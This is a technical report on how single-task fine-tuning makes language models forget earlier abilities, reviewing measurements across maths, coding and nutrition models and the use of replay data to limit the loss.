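# Fine-tuning a language model on a single task without losing its earlier abilities

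## What single-task fine-tuning is and why it disturbs other abilities

Single-task fine-tuning means training a language model further on examples of a single kind of task, such as summarising court rulings or answering questions about one firm's products. It is an inexpensive way to specialise a general model. The resulting model is usually better at that task than the original but worse at some others.

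In this report, the target task is the one task that the new examples teach, and a single-task corpus is a training set that contains only examples of that task. The parent model is the model before it is fine-tuned on that corpus. Forgetting is a measured drop, after fine-tuning, in something the parent model could do. Retention is how much of the parent model's performance remains.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions about those authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, fell by 19.6 points. Nothing in the training data about the invented authors contradicts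 the chemistry or law in that exam, so conflicting facts don't explain the drop. Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, gained about as much from the same data but lost 3.6 points on MMLU and 21.7 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The damage evidently depends on the model being fine-tuned as well as on the training data.

### How training changes a model

A language model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across a large, varied body of text. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and continues training on a smaller, chosen body of text. For example, in *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model of 205 million parameters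 on 30 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics.

Both stages lower a loss, a single number for how wrong the model is. For language models, the loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. A gradient step moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

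new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. If the gradient for some weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.00001, that weight falls by 0.00002. Most practical training uses a more elaborate update, but the learning rate still scales the step.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies the answers and the model learns to reproduce them token by token, as in the invented-author experiment. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. For example, the model writes eight attempts at each arithmetic problem, a program checks the final answers, and the update makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

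LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, limits how fine-tuning can change a model by freezing the original weights and training small additions to them. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA of rank 8 adds to it the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, and trains only the 65,536 numbers in those two matrices. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) used rank 8 on every linear layer of their models.

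The last tool is KL divergence, which measures how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. It sums p × log(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is the first model's probability for a token and q is the second's. Suppose the parent model gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, and the fine-tuned model gives each 50%. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the parent is then 0.37, whereas it would be zero if the two agreed exactly. A trainer can use KL divergence to measure drift, or add it to the loss as a penalty to limit drift during training.

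### An older problem

Neural networks showed this kind of forgetting decades before anyone fine-tuned a large language model. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) traces the discovery to two papers by cognitive scientists who wanted to use neural networks as models of human memory. In the earlier paper, from 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that add two. Accuracy on the old sums fell to 20% within five trials on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

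People forget more gradually. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers gradually lost their memory of one list of word pairs as they learned a second list that clashed with it. When McCloskey and Cohen ran a version of that experiment on their network, its memory of the first list again collapsed. In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found the same rapid loss of well-learned items across a family of memory models. Ratcliff tried several changes to the design, including starting with a network that already held memories, but none solved the problem.

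In the 1989 work, McCloskey and Cohen's network learned both word lists when it was trained on them together, so it had room for both. It lost the first list only when it was then trained on the second alone. Several groups tried bringing back some old items during the new training, which they called rehearsal, and French reports that every version reduced the forgetting. Rehearsal is now called replay, and in fine-tuning it means mixing general or earlier material into the fine-tuning data. The replay share is the fraction of the mixture made up of that material.

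Some of the old networks also relearned their lost material very quickly, an early sign that a forgotten ability may persist in some form.

Broad pretraining is not enough to protect a model from forgetting, although early research gave a reason to expect that it would be. McRae and Hetherington reported in 1993 that interference disappeared when they first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain. French explains that once a network has learned the regularities of a domain, new items look much like old ones, so learning them disturbs little. A modern language model has been trained on an enormous sample of human text, yet Qwen3-4B still lost about 20 percentage points on MMLU after fine-tuning on questions about invented people. Perhaps a corpus of only such questions is too unlike a random sample of text for the argument to apply.

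The collapse still occurs in small models. Marek and colleagues taught a language model of two million parameters to add, then reverse digits, then sort them, then add modulo 1,000. Under standard training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned the later ones. When the earlier tasks were replayed during training, the model retained them all.

Researchers call this problem the stability–plasticity dilemma. A system needs plasticity to take in new knowledge and stability to keep what it has. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, explain that a system with too much plasticity constantly forgets what it stored earlier, while one with too much stability cannot store new things efficiently. For example, fine-tuning with a learning rate of zero would preserve all of a model's earlier abilities but teach it nothing. It is less clear whether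 increasing one must always reduce the other. Marek and colleagues argue that it need not, provided that the training loss includes past data and the model has spare capacity.

### Why an update for one task reaches the others

The SFT loss is the average, over the training set, of the negative log-probability of each given answer. In a single-task corpus, every answer belongs to the target task, so no term in the loss penalises damage to other abilities. Two versions of the model that answer the author questions equally well get the same loss, even if one of them has lost its chemistry knowledge. Prashant and colleagues define an old-task loss in the same way on separate data, but they use it only to measure forgetting, not to train the model.

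This would do no harm if each task had weights of its own. Tasks share weights, though, and a step that changes a shared weight changes the output on every task that uses it. For a small step, a standard expansion gives the effect on the old task:

change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new) + ½η² (g_new · H g_new)

Here η is the learning rate, g_old and g_new are the gradients of the two losses, and H is the curvature of the old loss, or how sharply it bends around the current weights. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the first term is negative and training on the new task helps the old one, but if they point in opposite directions, it hurts. A parent model that already does the old task as well as it can is near a minimum of the old loss, where g_old is close to zero. The first term then nearly vanishes, so the change in the old loss depends mostly on the curvature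 term. That term cannot be negative near a minimum, so the step either leaves performance on the old task unchanged or makes it worse.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, studied sentiment classification, question answering and translation in four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much each connection inside a network contributes to a task by comparing a normal input with one that lacks the key information. They then measured how much the components on each task's 400 most important connections overlapped between tasks. Fine-tuning on one task generally worsened performance on a dissimilar one, and the drop was larger where the two tasks had more components in common.

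To test whether this correlation was causal, they froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned only the rest. This recovered part of the lost performance on the second task. Sharing is therefore one cause of the damage, at least in small models and on these tasks, but there may be others because the recovery was only partial. In the same study, the layers that changed most during fine-tuning were often not the ones that mattered most for the task, so the size of the weight changes may be a poor guide to the damage.

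### An example with two weights

A model small enough to work by hand shows the whole mechanism. It has two weights, a and b, and two tasks:

new-task loss = ½(a + b − 1)²

old-task loss = 4a²

Training starts at a = b = 0, where the old-task loss is 0 and the new-task loss is 0.5. Any pair of values for a and b that adds up to 1 solves the new task. The old task requires a = 0 and does not depend on b.

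We now train on the new task alone with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient of the new loss is a + b − 1 for both weights, which is −1 at the start, so the first step moves each weight to 0.1. The new loss falls to 0.32 and the old loss rises to 0.04. The second step moves both weights to 0.18, with a new loss of 0.20 and an old loss of 0.13. Since the two gradients are always equal, the weights stay equal and converge to a = b = ½, where the new loss is 0 and the old loss is 1.

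That damage was avoidable, since both losses are zero at a = 0, b = 1. Training missed that point because it went to the nearest solution of the new task, and the new-task loss does not favor solutions that leave the old task unharmed.

The damage was also hard to predict. At the starting point the gradient of the old loss is 8a, which is zero, so a straight-line (first-order) forecast made before training would predict no forgetting. Su and Zhang had a similar but less clear-cut problem in real models. Their first-order forecasts, built from measurements along one reference run, had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 with the actual effects of small weight changes. But five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on those forecasts failed. In the smallest Qwen3 model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked the method on.

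If we now mix in the old task, the training loss becomes the average of the two losses, each weighted by its share of the mixture. With equal shares and the same learning rate, a rises to about 0.09 over the first five steps, and then the old-task term brings it back to 0 while b goes on to 1, where both losses are zero. Any replay share above zero and below 100% leads to the same point, because it is the only place where both losses are zero, but a small share takes longer to get there. At 1%, the final approach is about eleven times slower than at 50%, so a run that stops early would still show some forgetting.

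If we remove b, the new-task loss becomes ½(a − 1)², which is zero only at a = 1. The old-task loss is still zero only at a = 0, so no value of a, the one remaining weight, makes both losses zero. The replay share now determines how the loss is divided between the two tasks.

| Replay share | Final value of a | New-task loss | Old-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
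| 50% | 1/9 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.001 |

Training only on the new task does four times as much damage to the old one as it did with two weights. An equal mixture of the two tasks almost preserves performance on the old task, but the new-task loss falls only from 0.5 to 0.40, so the model has hardly learned the new task. No choice of mixture share or learning rate removes the trade-off here, so someone has to decide how much performance on one task to give up for the other.

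A language model has billions of weights, but it also has thousands of earlier abilities that each limit where those weights can go, so it may not have a free weight as the two-weight version of the example does. Capacity does appear to matter, since *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) found less interference between tasks in larger models. Real models may resemble either version of the example, and everything that follows depends on which one.

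## Measuring what is lost when the corpus holds only one task

The fine-tuning loss contains no term for earlier abilities, so a trainer can detect forgetting only by running separate tests. Testing starts before training, with a written list of the earlier abilities the finished model must keep.

Which abilities a model must keep depends on its job. A model that estimates carbohydrates, fat, protein and energy from the description of a meal doesn't need its knowledge of contract law, but it still has to answer a French user in French, recognize when a text has nothing to do with food, and write its numbers in a form that an app can read. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained three models for this job, and the training nearly eliminated their ability to answer in the user's language.

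### Testing before and during training

The next step is to test the parent model on every item on the list, because a fine-tuned model's score means little without the parent's score for comparison. The parents in the nutrition study replied in the user's language only 77.3% of the time, so a fine-tuned model that did so 75% of the time would have lost almost nothing. Prompts, sampling settings and scoring should stay the same for every later run. The trainer should save each individual answer, since totals alone can mislead.

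Small tests can't reliably detect small losses, because a score of p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 70%, that is about 2 points on 500 questions and 8 points on 30.

Testing should continue at several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In the two-weight example above, the first two steps removed 59% of the new-task loss but caused only 13% of the eventual damage. If a real run behaves like that, an early checkpoint may be the best one to keep. Models also gain and lose individual skills during a run. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models failed at problems they had solved at previous checkpoints.

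### Losses in mathematics, coding and nutrition models

Tang and colleagues compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they were trained from. Sixteen were popular public models, eight trained on mathematics and eight on coding, all starting from Qwen2.5 models that could already follow instructions. The other three were nutrition models that the researchers trained themselves, updating all the weights over ten passes through 40,000 English meal descriptions.

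| Training | Test | Parent | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | **AIME 2024 (competition problems)** | 11.3 | 56.0 |
| | IFEval (following instructions) | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| | MathIF (obeying format rules in maths problems) | 50.1 | 21.3 |
| | MGSM (labelling the answer in the right language) | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Coding | **LiveCodeBench (programming problems)** | 20.1 | 55.5 |
| | IFEval | 75.0 | 45.1 |
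| | Writing exactly three comment lines | 31.5 | 19.1 |
| | SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| | FQuAD2.0 (the same in French) | 81.0 | 66.2 |
| | CoQA (questions within a conversation) | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| | ACPBench (planning) | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Nutrition | **Average error (lower is better)** | 35.3 | 16.4 |
| | Replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| | Recognising text that is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

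The rows in bold are the target tasks. The other eleven scores fell by an average of 33.2 points, or 23.7 without the two nutrition scores. A single model could do far worse than its group. One coding model with 14 billion parameters gained 41.8 points on LiveCodeBench but lost 73.4 on CoQA.

The nutrition losses are striking because the prompt, which was also used in training, included explicit instructions to reply in the language of the description and to point out any text unrelated to food. After training, a model responded to the greeting "Hello, world!" by estimating its carbohydrates. Every training example was an English description of a meal, so a model could ignore both instructions without raising its training loss.

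The exact size of these two losses is uncertain. Tang and colleagues searched the replies for phrases such as "contributes about", which the prompt recommended for describing each food. An English reply that used other words would have been counted as a reply in the user's language. The parent models may have produced such replies more often than the fine-tuned models, which had learned a fixed style, so the true drop may be smaller than 75 points. It is still very large, since the search found English phrasing in 98% of the fine-tuned models' replies to non-English descriptions.

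### When a loss is acceptable

Forgetting does no harm if the model never receives the inputs that expose it. Suppose a food app checks each message, sends English meal descriptions to the nutrition model, and sends everything else to the parent model. Users then get the nutrition model's better estimates, and neither of its two big losses affects them. How much forgetting the trainer can accept depends on how reliably the app sorts the messages.

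This arrangement fails when a single request needs both an old ability and the new one. MathIF consists of 420 maths problems with added rules, such as a ban on capital letters. On one problem about dividing polynomials, the parent model kept to lower case but got the remainder wrong, while the fine-tuned model found the right remainder but broke the rule by calling it R.

Averaged over the eight maths models, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers on MathIF from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the share of replies that were both correct and within the rules fell from 21.1% to 15.1%.

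Sending each problem to the right model helps only a little. Tang and colleagues calculated that a perfect router, which always picks the better of the parent's and the specialist's replies, would reach only 27.2%. Their own method, in which the parent reads the specialist's answer and then writes the final one, did somewhat better.

When each programming problem also asked for exactly three comment lines, the coding models, by contrast, improved after fine-tuning. Their share of fully acceptable replies rose from 6.4% to 15.2%, because the gain in working programs outweighed the decline in instruction following. No one could have predicted from separate scores for the two abilities whether the combined score would rise or fall, so the test should combine them if real requests will.

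### Scores that depend on the form of the answer

Most tests use a program to extract the answer from the model's reply, so a change in answer format can look like a loss of knowledge. Harmon and colleagues read individual replies from coding models and found some that stored the correct answer in a Python variable and printed it on the next line. Other replies gave a number instead of the letter of a multiple-choice option.

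OpenMath2 is a model with eight billion parameters trained on a large set of maths problems. Its score on maths problems with free-form answers rose from 3.7% to 16.5%, but its score on multiple-choice maths, corrected for lucky guesses, fell from 30.5% to 15.0%. The model probably became worse at answering multiple-choice questions. The two sets of problems cover somewhat different topics, but the same training is unlikely to have improved one kind of mathematical ability so much while halving another.

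One partial remedy is to put a few worked examples in the prompt to show the expected form. Qwen2.5-Coder, a general model that its makers trained further on code, seemed to have forgotten a great deal when Harmon and colleagues used an ordinary chat prompt, and much less when they added examples. The other partial remedy is to have a second language model read each reply and extract the answer. This left the overall pattern in their results unchanged but shrank the worst outlier.

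A trainer can score the same replies both strictly and leniently. The gap between the two scores shows roughly how much of the loss is in the replies' format. This loss still counts as forgetting if the product depends on the format, as when an app reads the model's output, but it may be easier to repair.

The name of a test can also be misleading. MGSM is a set of school maths problems in ten languages, but the MGSM score in the table above measures only whether the reply uses the right language's word for "answer". Its fall from 90.6 to 50.2 is a loss of output language and format, and does not show whether the models can still solve maths problems in Bengali.

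### Counting gains and losses question by question

A model's average score on a test can understate what it lost in fine-tuning, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Suppose the parent model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the fine-tuned model answers 700, a drop of 10 percentage points. Comparing their saved answers might show that 150 questions went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right.

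Harmon and colleagues count these changes separately:

forgetting = questions right before and wrong after ÷ all questions

backward transfer = questions wrong before and right after ÷ all questions

In the example, forgetting is 15% and backward transfer 5%. Some of those changes are just luck, however, so the researchers subtract an estimate of how many. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If its accuracy is a, lucky guesses then make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions, or 6.7% for the parent here. The expected share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is

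chance forgetting = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

which is 0.067 × 0.3, or 2%. Corrected forgetting is therefore 13%. (A negative result would count as zero.) The formula for chance gains gives the same 2%, so corrected backward transfer is 3%, and the difference between the two is still the 10-point drop in the average.

Under the same assumptions, the parent really knew the answer to (k × a − 1)/(k − 1) of the questions, or 73.3%. The model has lost 13 of those 73.3 points, or 18% of what it knew. The paper's worked example, a fall from 80% to 70% with no gains, gives about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.

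The correction is probably too small. It assumes that a question the parent guessed correctly is as likely as any other to be answered correctly the second time, although a lucky guess is less likely to be repeated. If the parent took the test twice with no training in between and guessed afresh each time, about 5% of the questions would go from right to wrong, and the formula would remove only 1.3 percentage points of that.

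Real models give more consistent answers across runs than this. INTELLECT-2, which Harmon and colleagues believe training barely changed, showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Losses of one or two per cent may therefore be noise. A trainer can measure the noise by running the parent model twice with different random seeds and counting the changes.

### Forgetting at different stages of training

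Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 groups of questions, running each test at least three times. The questions were mostly multiple choice and covered common sense, culture, language, logic, general knowledge, science and mathematics.

| Kind of training | Models | Forgetting (%) | Backward transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
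| Further pretraining on maths | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| General instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 3B to 32B; Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 6.7–10.8 | 8.2–11.4 |
| Reasoning, small data set | s1.1, 7B to 32B; LIMO 32B | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning, large mixed data set | OpenThinker, three versions | 2.9–12.6 | 5.3–9.7 |
| Large data set, code only | OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron 7B and 14B | 14.9–17.7 | 5.8–6.7 |
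| Large data set, maths only | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

The last two rows come closest to heavy training on a single-task corpus, and they show the most forgetting and little gain. Even in these rows, an average can hide the forgetting. On logic questions, 14.3% of the smaller coding model's answers went from right to wrong and 13.7% went from wrong to right, so its average hardly changed.

Larger models generally forgot less. Small data sets did little damage, even when they were narrow, as with s1.1 and LIMO. These comparisons cannot isolate a cause because the released models differ in parent model, data and training method at once. Harmon and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains the results for large data sets, although a broader mix of subjects seemed to help.

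The low figures for small data sets come from multiple-choice tests, which can miss a serious loss in the ability to follow format rules. By this measure, the 32-billion-parameter versions of s1.1 and LIMO lost only about 3 to 4% and gained more than they lost. But when Tang and colleagues tested both on MathIF, s1.1 gave correct answers that followed the rules 17.6% of the time and LIMO 22.9%, compared with 31.9% for the model both were fine-tuned from.

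### Does training on mathematics help or harm other abilities?

People often fine-tune on mathematics alone, partly because they hope that better reasoning will carry over to other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this by training Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 maths problems. Two SFT runs used solutions written by a larger model, one with a long stretch of reasoning before the answer and one without. A third run used reinforcement learning (RL), with a reward for correct answers.

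| Average score | Parent | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, short | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

The paper reports the last two averages in the middle row as 45.2 and 60.0, but averaging the four scores for each gives 44.1 and 51.0.

Maths training raised overall scores on the other reasoning tests whatever the method, but most of the SFT gain comes from ACPBench, where the parent scored 10.7% and the long-reasoning model 68.6%. Random guessing would probably beat 10.7% on a multiple-choice test, so the parent may have failed to answer in the expected form. On the other three tests in that group, the average barely moved, from 36.6 for the parent to 37.5 for the long-reasoning model. Scores rose from 42.6 to 55.9 on graduate-level science questions but fell from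 29.7 to 21.9 on programming. The RL model averaged 46.2 on the same three tests, so its gains did carry over to other reasoning.

The scores in the bottom row are also hard to interpret. On HaluEval, where a model judges whether a statement is factual or invented, the long-reasoning model fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the 2.3% must be mostly due to unusable answers. On CoQA, the model fell from 10.0% to 1.7%, whereas the parent models that Tang and colleagues tested scored 95.9%. Those were different parent models, and another language model judged their replies, so scores on the same test are not comparable across studies.

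The IFEval result is more convincing because the parent did well, at 69.2%, and the long-reasoning model's fall to 42.3% resembles what happened to the public maths models. The long-reasoning model's reply to a request for a short resignation email suggests how the damage comes about. It scattered words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" through its output, as it had learned to do when solving problems.

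Huan and colleagues also compared released models using a transferability index. The index is a model's average relative gain on a group of tests divided by its average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models in their main comparison had a negative index, and four of the five RL models had a positive one.

The sign of the index is useful, but its size is a poor measure of damage. In the experiment above, the long-reasoning model scored −41 and the short-reasoning model −250, although the long-reasoning model had kept less of its performance on those tasks. Its larger gain in mathematics made its loss look smaller. Relative gains also exaggerate changes in low scores. CoQA rose from 10.0% to 28.2% and alone accounts for 88% of the RL model's positive index. Plain scores before and after training are easier to interpret.

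The evidence is mixed on whether RL causes less forgetting than SFT. Tang and colleagues found that eleven RL-trained models averaged 42.6 on IFEval against 42.8 for their parents, but those parents had already been through SFT on reasoning and may have had less left to lose. Harmon and colleagues saw no systematic difference between SFT and RL among the released models they tested. The controlled experiment by Huan and colleagues is the best evidence, since both methods used the same problems and the same parent, but their SFT learning rate was fifty times the RL one, which could account for part of the difference.

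### Safety training as an earlier ability

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and to avoid false or unethical answers. Fine-tuning on harmless task data could weaken this behaviour like any other, since a corpus of programming problems, for example, contains no requests that the model should refuse.

Recent measurements are limited. Harmon and colleagues included a group of multiple-choice questions on ethics, law, truthfulness and safety. The coding model with seven billion parameters lost 14.2% on this group and gained 8.6%, and the one with 14 billion lost 12.3% and gained 6.8%, so both ended up about 5.5 points worse. s1.1, which started from the same parent as the seven-billion-parameter coding model and was trained on a small data set, lost 7.5% and gained 9.4%, a net gain of 1.9 points.

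OpenMath2 lost more, 19.5%, but that figure probably doesn't measure a loss of safety training. Its starting scores in the other categories are identical to those the paper lists for the Llama 3.1 base model, which had not yet been safety-trained.

The two coding models lost 28% and 20% of their parent models' knowledge in the safety group, almost exactly the same as across all subjects. Some of this loss may again come from trouble with the multiple-choice format. More importantly, a model that can pick the ethical option from a list may still help someone who asks for something dangerous.

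Testing refusals directly means sending the model harmful requests and counting how often it complies. HarmBench is a standard set of such requests. Tang and colleagues ran it on seven ordinary open models, which complied with between 9% and 28% of the requests. Versions deliberately altered to stop refusing complied with between 63% and 81%. This comparison shows that parent models differ a lot before fine-tuning and that the test can detect a large loss of refusals, but it is not evidence about the effect of harmless training data. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for public use should run a test like this on the parent and on each checkpoint, even if the corpus contains only recipes.

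### Which abilities suffer most

None of these three studies tracked a set of abilities across checkpoints, so they can show which ability had declined most by the end of training but not which declined first.

The largest falls, about 75 points each, were in replying in the user's language and recognising irrelevant input. Both figures come from just three models trained on very uniform data. Instruction following fell most consistently, by 19 points in the public maths models, 30 in the coding models and 27 in the long-reasoning model that Huan and colleagues trained. Reading comprehension in the coding models fell by 15 to 34 points, and planning by 11.

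Factual recall and reasoning seem to hold up better, but the evidence is mixed. The smaller of the two coding models that Harmon and colleagues tested had a net loss of about 17 points on culture, 16 on language, 7 on general knowledge and less than 1 on logic. The culture category has only two tasks, judging statements about sports and recommending films, so its high figure deserves little weight.

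The order also depends on the parent model. After the training on invented authors described earlier, Llama-3-8B lost far more on IFEval than on MMLU, as the pattern predicts, but Qwen3-4B lost heavily on MMLU. Someone who can run only a few tests should probably start with instruction following, output language and irrelevant input, then add a test of factual knowledge in case the model behaves like Qwen3-4B.

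## Choosing how much general material to mix in

Replay is the most direct remedy for forgetting because it includes earlier abilities in the training loss. Published recommendations for the replay share run from 1% to about 60%. The small examples above suggest one reason for this range. Any share above zero eventually preserved both tasks in the example with a spare weight, but every share was a compromise between the two tasks in the example without one.

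### An experiment in which mixing cost nothing

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, Reynolds (2025) trained Flan-T5-Base, a 250-million-parameter instruction-following model, to solve equations such as 24 = 1601c − 1605c. The ability at risk was natural language inference (NLI), which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four of the runs mixed in NLI examples as replay material, in different proportions.

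| Training data (maths : NLI) | Replay share | Maths accuracy | NLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent model) | – | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Maths only | 0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 15:1 | 6.2% | 11.7% | 83.8% |
| 7:1 | 12.5% | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| 3:1 | 25% | 11.7% | 85.6% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 12.0% | 86.2% |
| NLI only | 100% | 1.6% | 86.9% |

Training on maths alone pushed NLI accuracy below 40% within the first 1,000 steps. Accuracy ended at 16.5%, about half of what random guessing among the three possible answers would score, so the model had probably often stopped giving any of them. A replay share of 6.2% prevented this collapse. It did not measurably lower maths accuracy, since the 0.3-point gap is about the size of the standard error on 10,000 questions.

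Reynolds concludes that mixing removes the trade-off, but this experiment could easily have missed one. No recipe got the model past 12% on maths, so there was little room for mixing to lower maths accuracy. Flan-T5-Large, with 780 million parameters, reached 90.8% on the same kind of problem, though it trained on about five times as many examples. Each recipe had only one run, with a single random seed. Every mixed run also went through all the maths examples three times and added the NLI examples on top, so replay lengthened training without reducing the amount of maths training. The 1:1 run took about 9,200 steps, twice as many as training on maths alone.

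The biggest limitation is that the mixture included examples of the ability being retained. Even the 15:1 run used about 79,000 NLI examples, and all four mixed runs beat the parent on NLI because they included training on it. Someone who fine-tunes a general model wants to keep hundreds of abilities and can't include examples of each. The experiment is good evidence that a small share of examples from a task preserves the model's ability on that task, but it did not test whether those examples protect other abilities.

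### A formula for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, tested smaller replay shares with a broader measure of retention. They pretrained five models, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on general web text, then fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers from arXiv, company emails and DM Mathematics, the collection from which Reynolds took the equations. The fine-tuning corpora held between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and the replay share was 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5%. The combinations came to 1,500 runs.

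From each run they took the checkpoint with the lowest loss on unseen target text, and measured its loss on general web text. One formula, fitted separately to each kind of target text, predicts that loss:

L = L₀ + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

L₀ is the parent's loss on general text and L is the same loss after fine-tuning, so L − L₀ is the forgetting. D is the number of distinct tokens in the fine-tuning corpus. A larger corpus causes more forgetting because training takes longer to reach its best point, so the model drifts further from the parent. N is the number of parameters, and larger models forget less. The exponents β and α set how strongly D and N affect forgetting, and A sets the overall scale for the kind of text.

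The replay share p, written as a fraction, appears only in the factor 1 + Bp, which multiplies the model size N, so replay has the same effect in the formula as a larger model. For arXiv papers, B is 544, so a 1% share makes 1 + Bp equal to 6.44, and the model forgets as little as one 6.44 times its size would without replay. Since α is 0.74, the middle term shrinks by a factor of 6.44^0.74, or about 4. For DM Mathematics, α is also 0.74 but B is 9,135, so the same share shrinks the term by a factor of about 28. For Wikipedia, the factor is only 2. Replay helps most when the target text is unlike the pretraining text, which is also when forgetting is worst.

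The last term, E, is 0.05 or 0.06 regardless of the replay share. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with a very low rate, which improves the model a little, and fine-tuning raises the rate again and undoes some of that improvement. This would happen even if the fine-tuning data were only pretraining text.

Putting the fitted constants for arXiv papers into the formula, with a corpus of 30 million tokens, gives these predictions:

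| Replay share | Rise in general-text loss, 41M model | Rise in general-text loss, 1.27B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.06 |

A rise of 0.68 means the model typically gives the correct next token about half the probability it used to. In the small model, the first 1% of replay removes about two thirds of the damage, and the next 4% removes much less. In the large model, more than half of the damage is the floor, so replay can remove less of it.

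These predictions are rough where the effects are small. The formula's average error is 0.49% of the total loss, or about 0.015 for a loss of 3, while the benefit of 1% replay in the large model is only about 0.04.

A share of 1% is also very little text. In one typical run, the model had seen about 600,000 tokens of replay when it reached its best checkpoint. The loss on the target text hardly depended on the replay share, and Bethune and colleagues recommend 1% as a rule of thumb. They tested models without instruction training, drew the replay from the exact corpus used in pretraining, and measured forgetting as loss on that corpus, so their results don't show how much replay a chat model needs to keep following instructions.

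### When replay improves the target task

In some of those runs, a little replay even lowered the target loss. Kotha and Liang (2026) studied this effect directly in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They trained 150-million-parameter models on four billion tokens in total. The target task supplied only four million tokens, which they repeated many times. Whenever they added replay to fine-tuning, they shortened pretraining by the same amount, so every model had the same total training.

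The results are given as data efficiency, which is how many times as much target data fine-tuning without replay would need to reach the same loss. With the best replay share for each task, data efficiency was 1.87 for instruction following, 1.49 for maths and 1.09 for code. Code also tolerated less replay than the other two, perhaps because the general text contained almost no code.

The effect appeared in larger models too. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on human demonstrations of web navigation. Accuracy was 32.86% without general instruction data, and mixing some in improved it by up to 4.5%. This score measures how well the model's actions match recorded ones, not how often it would complete a task on a live website. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, and mixing in general text raised accuracy on Basque commonsense questions by up to 2%.

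They offer two possible explanations. Loss jumps sharply in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and replay may soften the jump or give the model more steps to recover from it. A model trained on a small target corpus can also overfit, memorising the examples and their quirks, and mixing in general text may limit this. Weight decay, a standard guard against overfitting that keeps weights small, helped less than replay and improved web navigation by less than 2%.

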